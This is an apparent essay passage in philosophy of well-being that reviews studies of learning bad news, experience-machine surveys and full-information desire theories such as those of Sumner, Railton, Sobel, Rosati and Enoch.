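All of this evidence compares people who already differ. Watching people find something out would be more informative, and genetic testing comes close to that. Huntington's disease is a fatal inherited brain disease that usually begins in middle age, and each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it. In *The Psychological Consequences of Predictive Testing for Huntington's Disease* (1992), Wiggins and colleagues followed 135 Canadians at risk. Some learned that their risk was higher than they had thought, some learned that it was lower, and the rest learned nothing new because they declined the test or it was inconclusive. A year later, both the people with bad news and the people with good news were less depressed than those who had learned nothing.

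Uncertainty about Huntington's disease was apparently harder to live with than a bad test result. However, most people at risk choose not to take the test, and those who take it receive counseling and may be the ones who expect to cope.

In *Disclosure of APOE Genotype for Risk of Alzheimer's Disease* (2009), Green and colleagues tested 162 adults who had a parent with Alzheimer's for a gene variant that raises the risk of the disease, and randomly chose who would learn their result. Over the following year, the people who learned their result were no more anxious or depressed on average than the people who didn't. Among those who learned their result, people with the variant were more distressed about the test than people without it. But the study excluded people who were already severely anxious or depressed, and having the variant doesn't make Alzheimer's certain.

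In *Outcomes of Prognostic Disclosure* (2015), Enzinger and colleagues interviewed 590 patients with advanced cancer, half of whom died within about five and a half months. Only 18% remembered a doctor telling them how long they might live. These patients typically expected to live 12 months, compared with 48 for the rest. Their estimates were still too hopeful but more realistic, and they were no sadder or more anxious than the other patients. Doctors may have been franker with patients who seemed able to bear it, so we can't conclude that frankness is harmless.

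Dufner and colleagues found that self-enhancement correlated with adjustment about as strongly in people in adverse circumstances, including physical illness, as in everyone else. In the 19 samples of people in such circumstances, the correlation was 0.16. These were illusions about oneself, though, and a patient with a modest opinion of her own abilities can still be quite wrong about her illness.

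### How much does this tell us about full information?

People can evidently learn some very unwelcome facts without becoming miserable for long, so accuracy and contentment don't conflict sharply in humans. But we don't know how people recover. A man who learns that he carries the gene for Huntington's disease may come to terms with it, or he may think about it less over time, and he would get the same score on a depression questionnaire either way. A fully informed agent has to be vividly aware of the facts, so it could recover only by coming to terms with them.

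Human moods can also change without any change in what people think of the facts. Someone's good mood may return because of sleep, medication or a tendency to adjust to almost anything. An agent whose feelings followed its judgments more closely might stay sad, or might never have been sad to begin with, and we can't learn which from experiments on students and patients.

These studies also cover very few facts, nearly all of them about the person who learns them. Nobody has randomly assigned people to understand the suffering of a million strangers. Doctors, aid workers and historians of atrocity may come closest in ordinary life, but they know a great deal about only a small part of such suffering, and they chose their work and can go home in the evening.

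## How do philosophers tie well-being to full information?

Many philosophers think that being wrong about your life can make it worse for you, even if your ignorance makes you happier. They have built this idea into theories of well-being in two ways. Some say that well-being is a kind of happiness or pleasure, but count it fully only if it would survive more information, or only if it is about something real. Others say that a person's good is what that person would want with full information.

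### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experience you liked. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, feeling as if you were writing a great novel or making a friend. In his 1989 version, reproduced in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, friendly beings from another galaxy offer the machines to everyone, so nobody needs you outside, and you forget that you ever plugged in. Nozick expected us to refuse. If we are right to refuse, our well-being depends on more than how our lives feel, and hedonism is false.

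Most people do refuse to enter the experience machine. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 77% of 1,642 philosophers surveyed in 2020 said they would stay out and 13% said they would enter. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers 2013) reports that 66 of 79 students preferred reality when asked Nozick's original question.

But people may refuse the machine for reasons unrelated to the value of reality. About a third of the students who turned it down in that study rejected some part of the story, as people do when they worry that the machine will break. Others may have shown *status quo bias*, an unreasonable preference for leaving things as they are. In 2010, Felipe De Brigard tested for this bias by asking students to imagine that they had been living in a machine all along and could now leave it. Weijers asked about a stranger called Boris, who has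 unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and must now choose one for good. Nearly all of Boris's most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. Rowland's *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017) kept Boris but made the two lives equally happy.

| Scenario | Asked by | Respondents | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| You can leave your present life for the machine | Weijers | 79 | 84% |
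| You are in the machine, and in reality you are in prison | De Brigard | 24 | 13% |
| You are in the machine, and in reality you are a millionaire artist in Monaco | De Brigard | 24 | 50% |
| Boris has lived in both, and the machine is much more enjoyable | Weijers | 77 | 45% |
| Boris has lived in both, and they are equally enjoyable | Rowland | 81 | 90% |

If De Brigard's students had cared about reality above all, nearly all should have chosen Monaco, yet half stayed in the machine. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still thinks status quo bias and risk aversion may explain why people refuse Nozick's offer. However, the machine is the status quo in his story, so the story may only have replaced a bias towards reality with a bias towards the machine. Rowland also points out that far more students stayed when the alternative was prison than when it was Monaco. They could have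 valued reality and still thought it was not worth a prison sentence.

Boris's story avoids the problem because he is equally used to both lives. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, broke down the difference of about 40 percentage points between this story and Nozick's. Giving Boris a history in both worlds accounted for about 12 points, choosing for a stranger instead of oneself for another 12, and removing other distractions for 16. Directly removing the influence of the status quo therefore explains less than a third of the difference, although people may also find it easier to set aside their attachment to the status quo when choosing for somebody else. Weijers had concluded that Boris's story gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only mental states matter.

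Someone can recommend the machine to Boris because it is so much more enjoyable, and still think that contact with reality is good for him. That is why Rowland made the two lives equally happy, and nine in ten people chose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that participants had no option to say the two lives were equally good. This may not have mattered much, since Rowland asked people to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 who chose reality said that it made no difference. A bigger problem is that choosing reality requires no loss of happiness, so even someone who is 95% sure that hedonism is true should choose it, in case hedonism is false. The result therefore suggests that most people give reality some weight, but it may be very little.

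People may also care less about reality in general than about certain people in it. In a later test by Weijers, 42% of 140 Americans thought it would be best for them to enter a machine. When he told another group that their friends and family had all gone into separate machines, so that they could never meet again, 68% thought entering would be best for them.

These surveys can't establish what is good for people, because a majority can want something that isn't good for them. But the surveys suggest that many people would trade some contact with reality for pleasure, and that fewer would give it up without getting anything in return.

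In another study that the encyclopedia describes, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill that makes people feel much better without changing what they perceive. The share who chose pleasure rose from 29% to 53%. The pill is closer to our question than the machine, because a fully informed agent could take it and be content while still knowing everything. The agent's feelings would no longer fit the facts, but about half the participants apparently found that acceptable.

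### Happiness that would survive the facts

Suppose Helen is content with her marriage and will never discover that her husband has a second family in another town. A hedonist has to say that her marriage is as good for her as a faithful one that felt the same. Wayne Sumner disagrees. In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), he identified well-being with *authentic happiness*, where happiness combines being satisfied with one's life and feeling good. His two conditions for authenticity are information and autonomy (quoted in Petersen 2009).

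Hawkins (2015), in *Well-Being: What Matters Beyond the Mental?*, explains that Sumner's information and autonomy conditions both concern what would happen if the person learned more. Happiness meets the information condition if gaining information would not undermine it. A person's values meet the autonomy condition if learning where they came from would not undermine them. So a woman who is satisfied with very little because her family taught her to expect nothing might fail the autonomy condition, even if she knows all the facts about her present life. *Authentic Happiness* (2010) argues that these conditions lead Sumner to an extreme form of subjectivism, the view that a person's well-being depends on their own attitudes.

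Helen doesn't have to know everything to pass the information test. Countless facts about her husband, such as the number of hairs on his head, would make no difference to her. But if learning about the second family would end her satisfaction with her life, her present happiness isn't authentic, and she is worse off than she thinks, though she can't tell this from her experience. Her neighbor Ruth, whose husband is just as unfaithful, might find out and say that they had been good years anyway. If so, Ruth's happiness passes the test.

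The test doesn't imply that somebody should tell Helen the truth. Learning it would end her present happiness rather than make it authentic, and she would be better off only if she later found a happiness that could survive what she knew.

It is also unclear which of her reactions should count. Helen might be distraught for a year and then decide that the marriage had been worth having. And some facts spoil our enjoyment without showing that we had made a mistake. A diner shown a film of stomach surgery would probably stop enjoying his meal, but he had not been wrong about the food. To exclude such cases, Sumner would have to require that the information give the person a reason to be less satisfied, and the theory would then need an account of which reasons are good.

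The young Siddhartha clearly fails the test, since he lost his happiness when he saw old age, sickness and death. Many other people might fail if the test required full information, since they are calm partly because they don't vividly grasp how much others suffer. But Sumner takes happiness to be satisfaction with one's own life. A woman who fully understood what a famine was like might be horrified by the world and still say her own life was going well. She would pass Sumner's test without being content with reality.

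### Pleasure in what is true

Fred Feldman kept closer to hedonism in *Pleasure and the Good Life* (2004). He thinks of pleasure as an attitude towards something, as when Helen is pleased that her husband is faithful. In one version of his theory, pleasure in something true adds more to a person's well-being than equally strong pleasure in something false. For example, if false pleasures count at a tenth of their strength, Helen's pleasure might add ten units to her well-being if her husband is faithful, but only one if he isn't.

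A review of *Pleasure and the Good Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that theories with such adjustments are still hedonist in spirit, because they don't take pleasures at face value. That seems right, since if truth can make one pleasure worth ten times as much as another that feels the same, how life feels isn't all that matters. But someone who was never attached to hedonism could accept this and still like the theory.

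Feldman's theory treats ignorance more leniently than Sumner's does. Suppose Helen is also pleased that her husband cooks on Sundays, which he does. Her pleasure counts in full because it is about something true, even though it would vanish if she learned about his other family. Similarly, Siddhartha was mistaken if he was pleased that his father would never grow old, but the flowers in the palace garden were real, and he could enjoy them all day without believing anything false. According to this theory, a person can have a very good life by attending only to pleasant truths, since the theory is more about avoiding error than about being informed.

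### Deception and ignorance

People might think something is wrong with Helen's life because her marriage isn't what she wants it to be, or because she doesn't know what it is like. Hawkins argues that philosophers have confused these two reasons, and that we can't tell from cases like Helen's and the experience machine which one matters.

A mother who has lost touch with her grown son wants him to flourish. If only events matter to her well-being, she is better off when he flourishes, even if she never hears about it. If only knowledge matters, she is better off when she knows how he is, even if he is miserable. Most desire theories imply the first view, unless she also wants to know how he is. They count a desire as satisfied when the desired thing happens, whether or not anyone *feels* satisfied.

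Hawkins finds it strange to say that events benefit people who will never learn of them. So she considers a third view, on which events can affect our well-being only if we know about them. This view seems to give us a reason to avoid bad news. Hawkins replies that we usually can't tell which news will be bad until we hear it, so we could reliably avoid bad news only by learning nothing. She also suggests combining the third view with the view that knowledge is good in itself. Learning bad news is then good for us in one way and bad in another, which seems to fit how people feel after learning something terrible that they wanted to know.

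Knowing the truth sometimes clearly does a person more harm than good. Hawkins borrows Sumner's case of Asta, whose son has been killed in a war. Asta hopes that he didn't suffer, but she wants to know the truth, and a soldier tells her in detail how much he suffered. Hawkins imagines that the images haunt Asta for the rest of her life and ruin it. Hawkins holds that knowledge that causes this kind of suffering can't be good for Asta, even though she wanted it.

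The knowledge Hawkins thinks valuable is also much less than full information. We need to know the main events of our lives, quite a lot about the people who matter to us, and how our projects have turned out. Once we know enough, learning more makes no difference in itself, so it may be harmless for a moderately funny man to think he is very funny. True beliefs are enough, even if we acquired them by luck. On this view, Helen has a reason to want to know about her husband, but not about every stranger who is in pain.

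### Starting from what people want

Full information matters more in theories that start from desire. These theories are appealing partly because it is hard to believe we could benefit someone by giving her things that would never interest her. Yet people often want the wrong things because they don't know enough. *Idealizing subjectivism* is the view that something is valuable for a person because an idealized version of that person would value it. Full-information theories of well-being are the main examples of this view.

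Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, builds up such a theory through four definitions. In slightly simplified form, something is good for me if and only if:

1. I desire it;
2. I would desire it if I had full information about it and its consequences;
3. I would desire it if I had full information about all the lives open to me, could understand that information, had experienced all those lives, and chose sensible means to my ends;
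4. my fully informed self, thinking about my situation, would want me to want it.

We can see what is wrong with each of the first three by following one person, though Shemmer switches examples. Marta drives a bus and wants to buy the bakery on her street.

### Telling Marta about the bakery

Marta doesn't know that flour dust would give her severe asthma. She wants the bakery, so the first definition implies that it is good for her, but running it would ruin her health. If she knew about the asthma, she would probably stop wanting the bakery, and the second definition would then correctly imply that it is not good for her.

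Heathwood points out that we could keep the first definition. Getting the bakery might be good for Marta in itself, because she wants it so much, and still be bad for her overall, because asthma would frustrate many of her other desires. This reply avoids guessing what she would want if she knew more, since she might long for the bakery even in the hospital. The case shows why philosophers find it natural to idealize her desires, though we don't strictly have to.

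Telling people the facts may not change what they want, as people trying to quit smoking often find. Richard Brandt allowed for this in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) by proposing *cognitive psychotherapy*, a process in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right times. Nobody may use praise, threats or moral language to push the person towards a particular result. Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive this process or if the process would produce it.

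Suppose Marta wants the bakery mainly because her father used to tell her that only failures work for somebody else. In cognitive psychotherapy, she would keep reminding herself in detail of her friends with ordinary jobs and good lives, especially when she felt ashamed of driving a bus. Her desire might fade. But if her father's remarks had affected her so strongly that no amount of reflection could weaken the desire, Brandt would have to call it rational. His test rules out desires that information can remove, which may not be the same as desires that rest on a mistake.

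Brandt also required only the information available to the person, in which he included the science of the day, rather than full information. If nobody had yet discovered that flour dust causes asthma, Marta could complete her therapy and still want to buy the bakery.

### Showing her other lives

Now suppose that flour is harmless to Marta and that she knows everything about the bakery and what would follow from buying it. She may still want it only because she has never considered becoming a nurse or a gardener. She may also know that bakers get up at three in the morning without knowing what it would be like to do so for twenty years. Shemmer gives the simpler example of choosing between two films. You can read all about them, but you won't really know how they would affect you until you have seen them.

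The third definition therefore gives Marta's informed self knowledge of all the lives open to her, along with the experience of living them. Shemmer isn't sure the informed self needs to know about the alternatives. One might think she needs this knowledge only to find out whether the bakery would be *best* for Marta, and that the bakery could be good for Marta even if nursing would be better.

In *Utilitarianism*, Mill had already asked for experience of the alternatives. He held that if all or almost all people who have experienced two pleasures prefer one of them, it is the more desirable pleasure. Some readers take this as a way of finding out which pleasure is better, not an account of what makes it better. Sobel (1998) disagrees in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, because Mill introduces his test while discussing what makes one pleasure more valuable than another.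 Even if Sobel is right, Mill's theory differs from the third definition because it ranks only pleasures and relies on other people's preferences, and Marta might hate what nearly all experienced people love.

Sidgwick considered defining a person's good as what that person would now want if he perfectly foresaw the results of everything he could do. This is close to the third definition, except that Marta would only have to imagine the other lives. Sidgwick didn't accept it because he thought a person's good is what reason tells him to want, not just what he would want if he knew more. But his formula inspired Rawls's account of how to choose a plan of life.

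### Letting her informed self advise her

The problem with the third definition is that all this experience would change Marta. Her informed self has spent one of its lives as a cellist and now wants to play difficult string quartets every evening. The actual Marta can't read music and finds quartets dull. Giving her a cello and a seat in a quartet would satisfy a desire she would have if she were fully informed, but it wouldn't do her any good. James Griffin, whom Heathwood quotes, had the same worry about caviar, which would be wasted on him unless somebody first trained his palate.

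Peter Railton's solution, in two papers from 1986, was to ask the informed self for advice. His definition, quoted by Shemmer, says that a person's good consists in "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue" if he looked at his present situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning. This is the *advice model*, and it corresponds to the fourth definition. Marta's informed self can want the quartets for itself without wanting Marta to want them. It might want her to want the bakery after all, with a partner who will do the early shift, or perhaps a few cello lessons.

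Railton's example is a traveler called Lonnie, who feels ill and wants a glass of milk. He doesn't realize that he is dehydrated, that milk would make him feel worse, or that clear liquids would help. An informed Lonnie who wasn't thirsty might not want anything to drink, but he would want the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids.

David Lewis gave a similar account of value in general, rather than well-being, in "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989). He held that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it after imagining it as fully as we can, and that to value something is to want to want it. Lewis and Railton both appeal to desires about desires. But the person in Lewis's ideal conditions considers what to want for his own part, while Railton's informed person considers what a less informed version of himself should want. Lewis also defined value relative to "us", and allowed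 that people unlike us might be disposed to value other things.

Many philosophers doubt that anyone could take in so many lives, or that an adviser who had done so would care about Marta. Others doubt that we could work out what such an adviser would want, though *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* argues that welfare economists can reasonably rely on some theories of this kind.

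### Well off and still dissatisfied

If the advice model is right, something is good for Marta when her informed self would want her to want it. We can infer very little from this about whether her informed self would be content, because an adviser can recommend an option just because the others are worse. If a man must either lose his leg or die of an infection, his informed self might firmly want him to choose the amputation, but neither of them has to be satisfied with a world in which those were his choices. Similarly, Marta's informed self might think that running the bakery is the best life open to her and wish that better ones existed.

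Full information may also leave someone wanting very little. Rawls imagined a talented man who wants only to count blades of grass in parks and on lawns. No fact seems likely to put him off. If he still wanted to count grass when he knew everything, these theories would imply that counting grass is good for him, and he might be perfectly content. But his contentment would depend on his unusual desires, since an informed person who wanted children not to die in pain would know that many do.

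Their deaths might not make that person's own life worse, though. In Sobel's example, you might prefer saving 10,000 acres of rain forest to getting an important boost to your career, without thinking that saving the forest would be better for *you*. If a theory counts everything we want when informed as part of our own good, no informed person can knowingly sacrifice their own good for something else. So most philosophers who hold such theories exclude some desires, especially moral ones. Sobel argues that they haven't found a convincing way to decide which to exclude.

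If we counted every desire toward well-being, each death would frustrate a desire of a compassionate and fully informed person, who would then be very badly off. If we excluded desires that concern only strangers, the same person might have an excellent life and still be deeply unhappy with the world. Kołakowski's worry was about compassion, so it mostly involves the desires about strangers that philosophers tend to exclude. Anyone asking whether to be content with reality still has to consider those desires, even if a theory of well-being leaves them out.

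An informed self might even advise its actual self to stay ignorant. Suppose that Asta hasn't yet spoken to the soldier and believes that her son died at once. Her informed self knows how he really died and what the knowledge would do to her, so it might want her never to ask. According to the advice model, it would then be good for Asta not to know, even though her informed self still would. Sumner's test, however, would discount any happiness of hers that the truth would end. So the two approaches can differ on whether her peace of mind is worth having.

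## Can a fully informed self judge what is good for the actual one?

On the advice model, what is good for Marta depends on what a fully informed version of her would want her to want. That adviser has to know what every life open to Marta would be like and still be enough like Marta for its opinion to matter. In the 1990s, several philosophers argued that nobody could meet both requirements. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concluded that theories of this kind are unworkable.

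He relied on the claims that nobody can judge certain lives without living them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another as she otherwise would have. If the first claim is right, Marta's informed self must live as a nurse rather than just read about nursing, and must also live as a gardener, a cellist and everything else she might become.

### One life after another

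On the *serial model*, the informed self experiences the lives one after another and remembers the earlier ones. But these memories prevent it from experiencing a later life as the actual person would. In one of Sobel's examples, someone who has already had many kisses can't find out what a first kiss would be like for a person who has never kissed anyone.

Memories can also change which life seems better. Suppose Marta's informed self tries gardening on a remote estate and nursing on a busy ward, and scores each life out of ten. The ward seems frantic if she starts there after years of quiet, while the garden seems lonely if she comes to it after years of company.

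| Order | Score for gardening | Score for nursing | Preferred life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening first | 7 | 5 | Gardening |
| Nursing first | 4 | 6 | Nursing |

Averaging the two orders gives a tie at 5.5. But Marta will live only one of these lives, without memories of the other, so the average doesn't describe anything that could happen to her.

The *amnesia model* avoids this. The informed self lives as a gardener, forgets that life, lives as a nurse, forgets that one, and continues through all the other lives. Then all the memories return at once, and the informed self compares the lives. It now gives gardening its 7 and nursing its 6, whichever it lived first.

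However, a woman who had grown to love silence gave the 7, and a woman who had grown to love company gave the 6. The person who remembers both lives is neither of them. She may recall how proud the gardener was of her first tomatoes and find that pride quaint, because remembering a life among hundreds of others is unlike living it. Sobel also thought the returning memories might drive the informed self insane. We could stipulate that she stays sane, but a mind that could withstand those memories might be too unlike Marta's to set the standard for her good.

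Even if the informed self remained intact, its opinions would change over time, so its advice today might conflict with its advice next year. Choosing one over the other seems arbitrary, and we have no obvious way to weigh them against each other. Shemmer adds that the informed self can never finish learning, because each further moment of life gives it a new experience.

### How precise must the ranking be?

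One reply is that Sobel asks for too much precision. A commenter on the essay *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* points out that we would distrust a theory of heaps that gave an exact number of grains needed to make one. If some of Marta's possible advisers favor gardening and others favor nursing, perhaps neither life is better for her. But they might all still agree that the bakery would be better with a partner who does the early shift. This seems the right reply to the problem of changing advisers, as long as the advisers agree fairly often.

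The essay itself, which the LessWrong user crazy88 co-wrote, makes a different suggestion while discussing Yudkowsky's proposal that a superintelligent machine should act on our "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what we would want if we knew more and thought faster. To work this out for one person, the machine could simulate many versions of her, developed from different starting times along different paths, and let them vote and trade with one another. Since no version would have lived all the lives, none would need amnesia, but they might misjudge the lives they hadn't lived. The essay accepts this risk because its aim is a good estimate of what a person values, whereas Sobel's opponents wanted a definition. The vote also depends on which versions are included. If most of Marta's possible lives would drive her mad, most of the versions in a random selection would be mad.

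In a comment on the essay, Yudkowsky questions whether we should trust the view from inside a life. He says that if he were a heroin addict, he would think heroin was a great idea, but he doesn't want anyone to count that as a reason to give him heroin. So living a life doesn't always make someone a better judge of it. This weakens Sobel's first claim, but it also weakens the theories he was attacking, which gave the informed self all that experience on the assumption that it would improve its judgment.

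### Personalities that exclude each other

Connie Rosati raised a similar problem in "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995), but about personality rather than memory. Norlin (1995), reviewing the paper, contrasts two kinds of choice. Someone can taste both licorice and peach ice cream without becoming a different person. But suppose she is choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. She has to feel it when she hurts a friend to appreciate the first life, and be someone who doesn't notice to appreciate the second. Rosati argued that an adviser who could fully appreciate both would have no personality of its own, and so no basis for preferring either life.

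Norlin replies that Rosati has raised hard problems for the idea of a fully informed adviser but has not proved that one is impossible. A novelist may imagine the lives of both a saint and a miser from the inside and still know which of them she would rather be. Her understanding of the miser is incomplete, while the adviser's is supposed to be complete. But the example suggests that people can understand lives very unlike their own without losing their own point of view.

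Rosati's other objection is that Marta may not care what her informed self wants for her. The adviser needs empathy to know how it feels when someone freely points out a friend's faults. If Marta has none, she may be as unmoved by the adviser's wishes as someone who hates chocolate would be by those of a chocolate-obsessed version of himself. Rosati also thought these theories identify people too closely with their present motives, since we sometimes want to become a different kind of person. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers that such ideals are among our present motives. A tactless woman who wishes she were kinder already has a reason to listen to an adviser with more empathy, but Beaulieu's answer doesn't help if she has no such wish.

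Norlin thinks a more modest theory could avoid these problems by requiring only what a person is capable of knowing. Rosati might accept such a theory, because she speaks of ordinary good conditions, in which a person is calm and aware of the available information. Don Loeb, another critic from 1995, warned against weakening the requirement too much. If only current science counts, then what is good for Marta changes when somebody publishes a paper on flour dust. Norlin's wording seems to avoid this, since Marta is capable of learning that flour dust is dangerous even if nobody has discovered it yet.

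### Vivid in which way?

David Velleman pointed out in "Brandt's Definition of 'Good'" (1988) that it matters how we present each fact, as well as how much one mind could know. Brandt wanted people to bring the facts to mind as vividly as possible, but a fact has no single most vivid representation. For example, we can tell a patient that ninety people in a hundred survive an operation, or that ten die. We can show her a film of a recovery or a film of a funeral. All of these may be accurate, but she might agree to the operation after one film and refuse it after the other.

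We could try to inform someone fully by showing her everything, but we would have to decide the order and how long she should spend on each item. Or we could say that the best representation of an experience is the experience itself. That works fairly well for nursing, but nobody experiences a 90% chance of survival, or a whole famine. Someone could learn about a famine by witnessing each death, but that would leave out how many people lived. She could learn that from a chart of the population, which would leave out what it was like to die.

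This matters for contentment as well as well-being. Vivid knowledge was supposed to make a calm newspaper reader troubled by suffering. If we can present the same facts vividly in several ways, the reader might be content after one presentation and desolate after another, and we couldn't tell from the facts alone which reaction should count.

In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Allan Gibbard described cases in which vivid knowledge would change what people want for no good reason. Someone who vividly pictured what goes on in other people's digestive tracts might no longer want to dine with friends. An honest official who dwelt on everything a bribe could buy might start taking bribes. Gibbard was writing about what it is rational to do. The bribe case is a weaker objection to a theory of well-being, since a bribe might really leave a dishonest official better off. The dinner case is a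 real problem for such a theory, since dinner with friends is presumably good for a person even if thinking about intestines would spoil it.

The advice model works well here. Marta's informed self may feel too queasy to eat in company and still want Marta, who isn't thinking about intestines, to accept the invitation. But this helps only if the informed self's disgust doesn't affect what it wants for Marta.

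### Looking down on the actual life

Sobel's last objection is that the informed self might despise the life it is supposed to judge. It has known the best lives open to Marta, so it could regard her actual life as we would regard our own after severe brain damage. Many people say they would rather be dead than live like that. If the informed self felt the same way about the life of Marta, who drives a bus and is reasonably happy, the theory would imply that death would be good for her.

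This would be a new reason for discontent, because it doesn't depend on compassion for people in pain. If nobody suffered and everyone was healthy, friendly and moderately cheerful, Kołakowski's worry would no longer apply. But a fully informed agent might still look at these people as a concert pianist looks at her own hands after a stroke, and see only what was missing. Sobel's informed self may find even other people's happiness unbearable to contemplate, while Mill's highly endowed being is hard to satisfy with its own.

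Yudkowsky suggests that the verdict comes from a known quirk in human judgment. We judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to our own situation, and losses typically hurt about 2 to 2.5 times as much as equal gains please us. The informed self's situation is so good that Marta's life looks like a terrible loss by comparison. An adviser that used one consistent scale would judge her life accurately and know that Marta would experience small improvements as gains.

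Suppose death is worth 0, Marta's life 40, and the best life the informed self remembers 100. Compared with that best life, Marta's life is a loss of 60 and death is a loss of 100. If losses count double, they feel like 120 and 200. So even a biased adviser should prefer Marta's life to her death, however dreadful it thinks her life is. To conclude that she would be better off dead, it would have to compare her life with the best one but treat death as no loss. People probably make this mistake when they say they would rather die than be disabled, but a fully informed self is supposed to be free of errors in reasoning.

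Full information also covers the worst lives Marta could have had, including ones with famine or torture. If the adviser remembers those, driving a bus may seem wonderful by comparison. In his example, Sobel assumes that the best lives would dominate the adviser's judgment. On the serial model, this might depend on whether the best lives came last.

Another commenter on the essay thinks the informed self would recommend raising Marta to its own level rather than letting her die. That might be good advice if it were possible, but the theory has to identify what is good for Marta among the options she has, and becoming superhuman isn't one of them.

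### Does the advice model escape?

A change of values is harder to dismiss than a bias. The informed self may have come to think that a life without great music or deep understanding is beneath it and worse than not existing. People make similar judgments about their own futures when they sign documents refusing treatment if they develop dementia. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a patient with Alzheimer's disease. A medical student who visited her thought she was one of the happiest people he knew. Dworkin asked what doctors should do if Margo had refused life-saving treatment while she was well, and he argued that her earlier decision would still have authority.

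The advice model helps a little, because an adviser who would hate to be Marta may still want her to enjoy her life. But the model doesn't guarantee this, since someone who signs a document like the one Dworkin imagined is also thinking about the patient's situation and wants the patient to die anyway.

Shemmer shows why it is awkward to require the adviser to care about Marta. A man may want his neighbor to clean their shared path more often, but his wish reflects what would suit him, not what would be good for the neighbor. The informed self's wishes for Marta might be like this, since the two have different goals. We could rule out such wishes by making the adviser benevolent, but benevolence seems to mean wanting what is good for someone, so we would be defining Marta's good in terms of itself.

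We could avoid the circle by telling the adviser to judge by Marta's own values and correct only her factual mistakes. It could then hardly conclude that her contented life is worthless. But it also couldn't recommend anything that Marta would come to value only after experiencing it, and getting such recommendations was one of the main reasons for consulting an informed self. So the advice model can probably escape Sobel's objection, but only if the adviser gives up much of its independence from Marta's current values.

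### Advice that Marta could accept

Shemmer reaches a similar result by asking exactly what the informed self is supposed to want. He considers four readings of the advice model. In his example, a man who dislikes bitter lemonade is about to drink a glass of it because he thinks it is gin.

1. The informed self wants him to stop wanting the drink right now. But he still thinks it is gin, so his desire would vanish for no reason he could understand. It would be strange to wish that on anyone.
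2. The informed self imagines that he has all its information, and asks what he should want then. But he would then be just like the informed self, and the model was supposed to keep the two apart.
3. The informed self wants him to have the desire after he learns that his informed self wants it for him. This avoids the mysterious change, but doesn't say what standards the adviser should use.
4. The informed self wants for him only what it could justify to him, or to somebody he has good reason to trust.

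Shemmer thinks only the fourth reading works. It handles the lemonade case, because the man wants gin and someone could prove to him that the glass contains none. But it covers too few cases. Suppose the man has only ever eaten chocolate ice cream, and his informed self has tried vanilla and loved it. According to Shemmer, nothing the informed self could say would justify switching to vanilla. Tasting it gave the informed self a new preference, but didn't reveal a better way to get something the man already wanted.

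He gives two further cases. A man in the mood for an action film sees the new James Bond and has a terrible time, although it is a good action film. A drama would have been better for him, but no evidence available beforehand could have justified wanting one. Another man hates gay people. His informed self has spent two weeks on an island with a gay man, which transformed that self's outlook. We may think the bigot would be much better off if he changed too, but he would conclude that the island had driven his informed self insane. On the fourth reading, neither the drama nor the change in outlook would be good for these men.

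Shemmer's argument is stronger in the case of the bigot than in the case of the film. We trust film recommendations from friends whose taste has matched ours, even when they can't prove that we will enjoy the film, and an informed self with a good record could earn the same trust. Shemmer would reply that no one can verify whether its enjoyment feels like ours, and that we can't appeal to enjoyment if desires are supposed to explain what enjoyment is. The first reply would also rule out a lot of advice that people sensibly take. The second matters only to someone who defines pleasure in terms of desire, and a desire theorist could instead count enjoyment among the things most people already want.

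Shemmer's claim that something must be justifiable to a person to be good for him is also debatable. Shemmer reasons that advice nobody could justify to him would be an imposition, but the informed self is imaginary, so it doesn't impose anything on anyone. If a drama would have delighted the man, it seems odd to say it wouldn't have been good for him just because nobody could have talked him into it.

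### The watch and the ice cream

David Enoch asked a more basic question in "Why Idealize?" (2005). If our desires make things good for us, why should we look past the desires we actually have?

Enoch compares a desire to a watch. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to clean your watch and change its battery, because the time doesn't depend on the watch. But if the time were whatever your watch showed, a flat battery couldn't make it wrong. Similarly, it makes sense to improve a person's desires if they are evidence of what is good for her. Subjectivists, who think that a person's desires *make* things good for her, can't give that reason. Enoch thinks that if they count actual desires, they get absurd results, and if they count only informed ones, they seem to rely on a hidden standard that doesn't depend on desire.

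Subjectivists might answer that informed desires give more plausible results. Enoch thinks this isn't enough, since many theories could fit our judgments and a good theory should also explain why those judgments are right. Subjectivists might add, following Lewis, that we all try to imagine an option fully before deciding whether it would be good for us. Enoch replies that we do this because we ordinarily assume there is an independent truth about value to find. He concedes that his argument leaves room for subjectivists who admit they are revising our ordinary idea of value.

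In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) defended the kind of theory he had criticized fifteen years earlier and still considered the most plausible available. He describes a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers clean her palate between flavors, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order. They can do this without any idea which flavor ought to win. Their precautions track an independent fact, what each ice cream tastes like to her, but don't require the assumption that one flavor is really the best.

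In the same way, Sobel argues, informing a person gives her an accurate idea of what her options would be like. If Marta wants the bakery only because she has a false picture of it, in a sense she doesn't want the bakery as it is. Her informed desires are more truly desires for the things themselves, so subjectivism itself gives a reason to prefer them. Sobel adds that someone rigging a theory to give the right answers would be unlikely to choose this one, because it is so hard to know what a fully informed person would want.

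This answers the comparison with the watch, but it justifies requiring only something weaker than full information. Marta needs an accurate idea of the bakery and its rivals, and most facts are irrelevant to that. Sobel notes that Lewis required only perfectly accurate imagination, not knowledge of every truth.

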